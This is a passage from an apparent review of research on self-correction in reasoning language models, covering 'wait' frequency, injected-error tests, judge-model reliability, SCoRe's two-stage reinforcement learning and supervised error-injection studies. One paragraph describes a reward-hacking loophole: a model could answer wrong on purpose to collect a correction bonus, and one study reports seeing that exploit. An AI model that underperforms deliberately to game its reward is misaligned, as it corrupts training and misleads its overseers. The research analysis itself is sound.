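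The team had to add a specially designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification from the smaller model. They conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. Another possibility is that the trillion-parameter base model already wrote this way more often. The reward for right answers would then have had more of this behavior to reinforce, as it did in Qwen compared with Llama. The team's observation that the trained model sometimes writes things like "I might have a brain fart here" points toward this explanation, since they suspect it picked up such remarks from internet forums during pretraining.

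*Ring-Zero* doesn't report how often the base model verified its work or wrote step headings before training, so readers can't tell whether reinforcement learning created these behaviors or made existing ones more frequent. A simple test would be to sample the base model on the same problems with the same prompt and count the instances, as Gandhi and colleagues did for Qwen and Llama.

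## What "wait" and other signs of reflection show

A before-and-after count of this kind is easiest to make for a single word. Kou and colleagues counted "wait", the word behind R1-Zero's "aha moment". They had 120 finished models solve problems from MATH-500 and measured how often each wrote the word per 1,000 tokens. They also counted it in earlier versions of the models, where developers had published them, to find out when in training the word first appeared. They treated it as absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, or one use in 20,000.

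### Where the word comes from

In 18 zero-RL runs, the base model did not use "wait". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points in these runs, but in 17 of them the trained model still used the word rarely or never. One of the 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero, raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The base model scored low partly because of the prompt format.) Kou and colleagues also searched three of their own runs for substitutes such as "hmm" and "hold on" and found almost none. When those models began a sentence with a word that can signal a change of mind, that word was nearly always "however".

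Supervised fine-tuning had a very different effect. Of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces (long chains of thought, usually from another reasoning model), 13 began using "wait", which their starting models did not use. The other opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. *Understanding Aha Moments* reports that sentences from DeepSeek's fine-tuned models often begin with "Okay", "Hmm" or "Wait", while those from comparable models without that training more often begin with words such as "First" or "According". The fine-tuned models seem to have learned this style from the examples.

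The word's history is clearest in OLMo-3, because its developers released versions from every stage of training.

| Stage of OLMo-3 (7 billion parameters) | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| RL-Zero, its zero-RL version | 84.9% | 12.68 |

Mid-training, which included reasoning traces, made "wait" about 100 times as common. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning amplified an existing habit, though the timing alone can't show which documents the model learned it from.

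Amplification also depends on how developers run the training. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 updates with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, "wait" became slightly less common. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. The word's rate fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The length limit did not cause the drop, because the word also disappeared when they allowed much longer answers. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama kept the backtracking it had learned from examples, probably because backtracking helped it find solutions, while the planted "Wait" did little to help Qwen.

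The exception among the 18 zero-RL runs was General-Reasoner, trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." In a larger Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe, the word stayed below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the smaller model, since Qwen3's pretraining had a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text. Evidently, reinforcement learning can bring a nearly unused word into regular use, though this seldom happens.

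A model can reflect without using words such as "wait", as Kou and colleagues acknowledge. The model in *Logic-RL* corrected itself without the conversational tone of R1-Zero, according to *Understanding Aha Moments*. Qwen kept discarding wrong attempts at Countdown after it stopped commenting on them. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a pretrained Qwen model on MATH-500, and it reflected in its own style. Partway through a numbered solution, it wrote a step headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences".

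Such cases made up only 0.6% of the pretrained model's answers. Zhu and colleagues then gave it the opening of a solution by a fine-tuned reasoning model, cut off just before the word "wait". With this opening, the pretrained model reflected in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that pretraining had already given it the capacity to reflect. That is plausible, but some of the increase may be imitation, because the borrowed text was in a conversational style in which "wait" is a natural next word.

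### Planting errors

A model that writes "wait" more often may be detecting more mistakes, or it may be using the word more whether or not there is a mistake. Kou and colleagues separated these possibilities with what they call an injected-error test. They took the correct opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both versions. They then recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. The hit rate is how often it did so after the error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it did so after the correct steps.

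Suppose one model has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has rates of 84% and 50%. The model with the higher hit rate seems better at noticing errors, but it also writes "wait" after half of the correct openings. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

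The function $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Both models therefore have a $d'$ of about 1, which means they distinguish errors from correct steps equally well and differ only in how readily they write the word. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% would have a $d'$ of about 2.

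In OLMo-3, the hit rate for "wait" rose from 47.1% in the base model to 73.7% after RL-Zero, while the false-alarm rate rose from 19.9% to 25.4%, which increased $d'$ from 0.77 to 1.29. The trained model wrote the word more readily, but it also became better at distinguishing errors from correct steps. This contradicted the prediction Kou and colleagues had made before the experiment, that the word would lose its connection with errors.

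This is some of the best evidence that rewarding right answers can make a model better at noticing mistakes, which is one half of self-correction, but it comes from a single training run. Reinforcement learning changed sensitivity much less in two OLMo-3 models that had already had supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For the whole set of reflective words, $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger. All the planted errors were arithmetical, and the test did not measure whether the model then repaired them.

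Even after training, "wait" is weak evidence of an error. Suppose that one step in 20 is wrong and that the measured rates apply to ordinary solutions. In 1,000 steps there would be 50 errors. The base model would write "wait" after about 24 of the errors and 189 of the correct steps, so about 11% of its uses would follow an error. The trained model would write it after about 37 errors and 241 correct steps, which raises the share to about 13%. On one problem that both models solved in a similar number of tokens, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the trained model 36 times, including in the remark "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

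### When a language model counts the revisions

To avoid relying on single words, researchers often have another language model label the behaviour, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Kou and colleagues checked how well two such judge models could recognize revisions, meaning sentences that change an earlier value, reject an earlier statement or restart a derivation. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences, some from the OLMo-3 base model and some from late in RL-Zero, without knowing the judges' labels.

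| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions in the base model | Revisions late in RL-Zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

According to the human panel, revisions became much more common during training. Qwen's labels showed them becoming half as common, because Qwen labeled many passages in the base model's text as revisions when the panel did not.

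The usual check, measuring a judge's overall agreement with the panel, would not have revealed the problem. Qwen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other judge, which got the trend right, scored only slightly higher, at 0.71. Overall agreement can look acceptable even when a judge makes more mistakes on one stage of training than another, which can create or hide a trend.

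With only 60 sentences, the panel's own figures are imprecise. The 15.9%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small, old model, and a stronger judge would probably do better. The result does not overturn Gandhi and colleagues' findings, which rest mainly on how accurately the models solved puzzles after being prepared in different ways. But when a language model is used to count behaviours, people need to check its counts on text from both before and after training.

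Poor judging also undermined another experiment by Kou and colleagues, who inserted "Wait," after a correct step to test whether the word itself makes a model revise what it has written. By Qwen's labels, the word did prompt revisions, and did so more strongly after reinforcement learning. But Qwen identified only 27% of the revisions that people found in a sample of the continuations, and an automatic rule for detecting changed values was even less reliable. Kou and colleagues therefore call the experiment inconclusive.

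### Whether reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, gave a language model the simpler job of only finding each line in a chain of thought that stated a possible final answer. A program then checked whether each answer was right. People reviewed 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94% of them. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first answer as reflection, so they could measure first-attempt accuracy and final accuracy separately.

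They analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and others by imitating a stronger model. For every model, over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total. Text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

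The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right and have nothing to correct. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right at first, and then reconsiders each answer four times. If it corrects three wrong answers and spoils no right ones, fewer than 1% of its 400 reflections are corrective, but it has fixed 15% of the answers it first got wrong.

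Still, the models used this effort poorly. They reached a first answer earlier on easy problems than on hard ones, and then reflected more.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which bears most directly on whether such training teaches self-correction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Better first answers accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the balance between wrong answers that reflection fixed and right answers it spoiled hardly changed. But both models had already learned long reasoning from supervised examples, so the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

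Imitation produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets from them, cutting the solutions off at the first answer in one set, at the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least, but it led to accuracy 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and more successful reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer.

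Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a good one from the start. Training on examples of successful correction had no special benefit. When the researchers varied the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all, accuracy barely changed, and the chance that the model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed at around 4% to 6%.

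All these figures leave out corrections made before a model first states an answer, because Kang and colleagues start counting only at that point. If a model corrects a slip earlier, the solution can still count as a successful first attempt. DeepSeek's "aha moment" came before any answer, so it would not count as reflection either. More than half of every model's tokens came before the first answer, so the gains in first-answer accuracy may include many uncounted corrections.

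The injected-error test does cover this earlier part of a solution, and OLMo-3 became better at noticing errors there. But the test does not show how many errors the model repaired. The other evidence is less favourable, since according to Kou and colleagues, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found that changes of direction in the middle of a solution did not become more common during GRPO training.

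### Removing and strengthening reflection

Removing reflection tests its contribution more directly. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognize when Qwen3-8B had stated a possible answer, and stopped the reasoning there. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The loss was largest on the 2025 AIME, where accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers. The small model may have stopped some solutions too soon, so these figures may overstate the value of reflection. They suggest that reflection corrects a useful minority of errors but uses many tokens.

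Zhu and colleagues changed the amount of reflection by intervening inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They recorded the hidden states just before "wait" and compared them with those at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, when no reflection followed. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction $v$ associated with reflection. They then replaced each hidden state $h$ in one layer with

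$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle,$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the state already points in that direction. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the tendency to reflect and a negative one weakens it, without any further training.

| Model and test | Reflection weakened | Unchanged | Reflection strengthened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 91.2% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
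| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, 2024 AIME | 52.9% | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | not tested | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2024 AIME | not tested | 3.9% | 16.1% |

In the DeepSeek model, which already reflected often, weakening the tendency to reflect lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.9 points and shortened answers by about a quarter to a third. The drop is close to the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues attribute to reflection, although the two groups measured different things. Strengthening the tendency made the model's answers on MATH-500 two and a half times as long and raised accuracy by less than a point. In the ordinary Qwen model, which seldom reflected, strengthening it raised accuracy by 12 points on each test.

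Longer answers alone evidently don't explain Qwen's gains from the internal change. When Zhu and colleagues instead made it continue by adding the word "wait" whenever it was about to stop, it wrote even more text on MATH-500 but reached only 46.0%. It is less certain that the internal change helped by producing corrections, because Zhu and colleagues report only final accuracy. The same direction could also make a model more careful from the start. The change slightly lowered Qwen's score on a set of graduate-level science questions.

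Other interventions have given mixed results. In a review of this work, Kou and colleagues report that suppressing words such as "wait" lowered accuracy in experiments by Qian and colleagues (2025), but did little harm to models trained with reinforcement learning in experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025). They also cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that reversals in a model's text tend to occur where its internal states show a shift in its predicted answer. At least some reflections therefore accompany a real change in the model, even if many others do not.

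### Tasks without a single right answer

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes mistakes relatively easy to recognize. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models on a more open task, supplying four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, the bat costs \$1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy an existing test question.

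The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and find and adapt existing trick questions in the other half. Three language models graded the results. When a question failed, the researchers asked the model to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

The models achieved this apparently large improvement by retrying only the questions that had failed, so their scores could not fall. Huang and colleagues had criticized earlier studies of self-correction for the same design. The correction was also not intrinsic, because the models were given outside information about which questions had failed.

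A second attempt would have raised the score even without reflection. If each failed question had another 23% chance of success, the final score would be about 41%, not far below the result. The same calculation predicts 31% for invented questions, where the models reached only 28.1%, and 49% for adapted questions, where they reached 60.2%. Reflection may therefore have helped when there was existing material to search. Weatherhead and colleagues also included a plain retry with no advice, which worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, did better.

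When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues would have expected 75% by chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly reasoned that a well-known riddle about lily pads was not part of the test, and submitted it. Given a second chance, it justified the same riddle again. The five reasoning models in the study improved by about 22 points on average, as did the other three models.

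The language models used as graders agreed only moderately with human graders, and all eight models studied date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer systems still have a related weakness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, in which none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

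## Training a second attempt: SCoRe and its supervised rivals

Training that rewards only the final answer produces reflection that seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers can instead reward the correction itself. The best-known attempt is SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model solves a problem, receives a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and writes a second solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so any correction is intrinsic. SCoRe is a form of RLVR, and its reward does not use human preferences.

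In one example, the problem reduces to finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24 and correctly answers 3.

### What imitation taught

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, attempt problems from the MATH dataset twice, and built training examples from its solutions using two methods. STaR kept only cases where the second attempt corrected the first, while Pair-SFT paired wrong solutions with correct ones. They also tried adding examples where both attempts were correct, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The table gives shares of all 500 test problems.

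| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every STaR training example had a wrong first attempt, and the model trained on them changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both attempts were right prevented most of these errors but halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. When the same kind of examples were added to Pair-SFT, the model's second attempt never changed whether an answer was right.

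Kumar and colleagues call this second problem behaviour collapse, in which the model settles on one narrow way of revising, usually changing little or nothing. They also identify a distribution shift, since the examples contain mistakes that the model made before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. To test for this, they gave the Pair-SFT model a fixed set of first attempts by the original model. Its correction rate on these rose during training, even on new problems, but fell on its own current first attempts.

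### Why rewarding the second answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning should remove the distribution shift, because the model trains on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the behaviour still collapsed, and the model soon rarely changed its answer on the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow.

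The reward allows this because two strategies can produce a correct second answer on the training problems and so earn the same score of 1. The model can give a wrong answer and then correct it, or it can learn to give the right answer at once and repeat it. On new problems the model will sometimes be wrong at first, and then only the habit of correcting helps. But the training reward is no higher for correcting a mistake than for repeating a right answer, and learning to answer well and repeat is easier.

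### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe therefore starts with a stage that makes the easier route unattractive. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two attempts at problem $x$. The first stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the base model would have written, including its mistakes. The model can then increase its reward only by writing better second attempts. For mathematics, the penalty's weight, $\beta_2$, was 0.1, ten times the weight of a general penalty that covered both attempts throughout training.

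The second stage lifts the special penalty and rewards both attempts, but adds a bonus to the second:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the first | Bonus | Reward for the second, with bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

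Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer and repeating a right one would both earn a reward of 1 on the second attempt. With it, the correction earns eleven times as much. Whatever the first answer was, a right second answer still earns the most, because the first answer's part of the bonus is already fixed. The bonus mainly changes how strongly each case affects the update, so that the model learns most from second attempts that change whether the answer is right.

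The table also shows a loophole. Over both attempts, a mistake followed by a correction receives a total reward of 11, while two right answers receive only 2, so a model might learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt gains nothing from a later correction. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) use a related reward that also gives credit for correcting a flawed first answer, and they report seeing this exploit in their own code.

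### Results on mathematics

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0% of the test problems on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, a gain of 4.4 points. The base model's accuracy had fallen by 11.2 points between attempts, a difference of 15.6 points. Nearly all of that difference, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%). The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers (5.8% instead of 4.6%).

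The base model fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 correct ones, while the SCoRe model fixed 29 and spoiled 7. The Pair-SFT model fixed 27. The SCoRe model also had fewer wrong first answers to fix than the base model, 200 instead of 237, so the share it fixed was higher, at 14.5% compared with about 10%. However, a difference of six problems is weak evidence that it was better at repairing mistakes.

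SCoRe clearly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. A model that always repeated its first answer would have closed 11.2 points of the 15.6-point gap without correcting anything. The SCoRe model did better because it kept fixing wrong answers and mostly stopped spoiling right ones. Of the reviews that changed whether an answer was right, 29 of 36 were improvements, compared with 23 of 102 in the base model. Telling good answers from bad ones is part of self-correction, and the chat models of 2023 lacked that ability.

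The comparison depends heavily on how badly the base model reviewed its work, and newer models review theirs better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that simply asking models to review their answers improves the results of most models it tests without extra training, although they still changed right answers to wrong ones at rates of up to 13.25% on two hard benchmarks.

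Kumar and colleagues removed one part of SCoRe at a time to see what each contributed:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain from review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

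The single-attempt run, the closest to ordinary RLVR, produced the best first answers, but review still made them worse. This is good evidence that rewarding right answers does not by itself enable a model to review its work on request. Yet ordinary training removed most of the harm, shrinking the drop after review from 11.2 points to 2.4, even though nothing in this run rewarded review.

The same run's first answers were right 61.8% of the time. The full SCoRe model reached 64.4% after writing two solutions, which is only 13 more correct answers. The other ablations' gains differ from full SCoRe's by about two points, or roughly ten problems each, so their exact order means little.

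A fairer test of the second attempt compares revising solutions with sampling more of them, keeping the total number of solutions the same. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 7.4 points when they sampled 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote, but by 10.5 points when they sampled 16 and had the model revise each one once.

They trained the model to revise its answer only once, citing infrastructure reasons. When they asked the trained model to revise further, up to ten attempts in total, its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They also noticed that it sometimes corrected itself within a single attempt, which the reward did not specifically encourage, but they do not report how often.

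### Results on programming

On code, SCoRe taught the model to fix more of its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on the short programming tasks in MBPP and tested it on those in HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The improvement between attempts therefore grew from 3.0 points to 12.2. Of that 9.2-point increase, 7.3 points came from fixing more incorrect programs and 1.9 from breaking fewer correct ones.

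This is stronger evidence of learned repair than the mathematics result, because better first answers cannot explain it. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the number of fixed programs rose from 13 to 25.

The programming results also show the distribution shift, since Pair-SFT learned to repair another model's mistakes but not its own. In a separate test, the models had to repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an earlier Google model. Pair-SFT raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly matching SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model reviewed its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell by 1.8 points.

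### SCoRe on other models

Later uses of SCoRe have had mixed results. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models with their own version of it, on general questions instead of mathematics or code. Average accuracy on ten tests rose from 60.9% to 64.0% for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 55.9% to 48.2% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a practical difficulty with reasoning models. The input for SCoRe's second attempt includes the whole of the first, which can be very long, and the rewritten solutions often reached the length limit.

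Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe's training on Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B. The average score for first answers over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. They then tested whether the models could tell good objections from bad ones. They gave each model a first answer from its base model and an argument against that answer from Gemini-3.8-flash.

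The base version of Qwen3-8B kept a right answer when given a wrong argument against it 30.6% of the time, and the SCoRe version did so 26.9% of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 7.2% and 7.9%. All four models switched at least 97% of the time when the answer was wrong and the argument right. The models usually accepted whatever objection they were given, with or without SCoRe training.

SCoRe never trains a model against opposing arguments, so this tests whether what the model learns carries over to a new situation, and evidently it does not. The runs were also short, with 250 updates for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with the 3,000 that Kumar and colleagues used for mathematics. The models might have learned more from longer runs.

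### Inserting errors into the examples

Kumar and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised methods that used the model's own text. A developer could also construct the corrections artificially, which would take much less computation than reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect trips can drift across the lane because it never learned to steer back, and developers can prevent this by training it on artificially displaced views of the road.

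Wu and colleagues trained three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four inserted errors. In one multiplication, for example, a false carry turns the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 into 106,252. The next line reads "Ah! I made a mistake", and the one after gives the correct sum, 96,252. Training covered the admission and the correction but skipped the error itself, so that the models would not learn to make it.

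In the tests, the models continued solutions that had been cut off just after the first error. Some of these errors came from the program that had produced the training errors. Others came from a twin model trained only on correct solutions, to represent the mistakes such a model naturally makes.

| Model and task | Recognized inserted errors | Recognized natural errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
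| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognizing an error did not guarantee correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time.

The inserted errors may have been unrealistic. Wu and colleagues checked this for multiplication by taking 100 solutions with natural errors and generating 10,000 artificial errors at each point where a natural one had occurred. Depending on the model, the artificial errors included the exact natural error in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases. They report no such check for Sudoku, so the fall from 94% to 8% could partly reflect unrealistic errors. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% on multiplication cannot easily be explained this way, because its artificial errors included the natural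 one in 99.0% of cases.

A plausible reason is that a model can detect an inserted error by comparing it with what it would have written. If it would have written 96,252 and the text contains 106,252, the two numbers differ. When the mistake is its own, there may be no difference, because the model assigns the wrong number the highest probability. This would also explain why Qwen sometimes wrote that there was a mistake and then repeated it.

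Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been uniquely effective at teaching self-correction. But they did not train any model with reinforcement learning, so their experiment cannot show that it would have done better than their supervised method on these tasks. The supervised method also had some success, raising the accuracy of the Qwen and Llama models on Sudoku by about 10 points. Their test was also strict, because it counted an error as recognized only if the model admitted it in the very next step.

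### Supervised examples that did help

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reports a much better result from supervised examples. Tsui wanted to know whether models fail to correct errors because they cannot, or because they do not try. The benchmark places the same wrong text either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then lets the model continue. If a model usually reaches the right answer in the first case but not the second, it had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

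$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

If a model recovers from 50% of the user's errors and 10% of the errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 80%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced the model's average blind spot over three sets of problems by 76.0%. The blind spot shrank mainly because the model got better at correcting its own errors, not because it got worse at correcting users' errors. On the grade-school mathematics problems, the blind spot was 97.1% before training, so the model recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own reply. After training, it recovered from 36.3%. Over 98% of the training traces were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model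 learned a general habit of correction.

A third study, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can learn to attempt self-correction more often without getting better at it. The researchers added a signal to a model's internal states while it answered a question, pushing it toward an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B occasionally stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. They tried to teach this to the 8-billion-parameter Llama, using examples in which another model starts off topic, admits it and recovers. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

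### Why the supervised results differ

The three results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different errors. Tsui's 76% comes from errors that the benchmark inserted into the model's reply. Wu and colleagues' models also did well on inserted errors but failed on natural ones. Tsui notes that the size of the blind spot reflects the controlled design and is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. For those mistakes, Tsui has only a lower bound. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when the errors were presented as a user's.

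The training examples differed too. Wu and colleagues' examples contain a random slip, a stock phrase and an immediate one-line fix. Tsui's came from reasoning models, whose text includes doubts, checks and changes of approach. Many such models were trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what Llama learned by imitation may have originated in that training. DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama models, which learned from 600,000 reasoning traces, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the models Tsui compared them with.

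The studies also measured success differently. Tsui counted right final answers, which lets a model correct an error several lines later. McKenzie and colleagues counted a restart as successful if a judge model scored the last attempt above the first. The unwanted signal stayed on throughout, which may have limited what any training could achieve. When they gave the larger Llama model off-topic text without the signal, about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under the signal. They therefore present the flat success rate as the result of one training recipe, not a general limit on fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned model restarted more often, it still recovered more often in total.

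None of these three studies trained a comparison model with reinforcement learning. The most direct comparison is still in SCoRe, where the same model on the same problems gained 4.4 points from review when trained with reinforcement learning and at most 1.8 when trained on supervised examples. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that learn to correct themselves from their own data, for which they argue reinforcement learning is essential. This leaves open how well a model could learn by imitating a better one.

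Reinforcement learning isn't always enough, either. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes applying GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean. When given their earlier wrong solutions to 200 mathematics problems, the trained models had not learned to correct themselves in Korean.

### S²R: examples first, then reinforcement learning

Several successors combine the two kinds of training. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. The model tries again if its check finds a mistake and otherwise stops, whereas SCoRe's model revises when it receives a fixed instruction.

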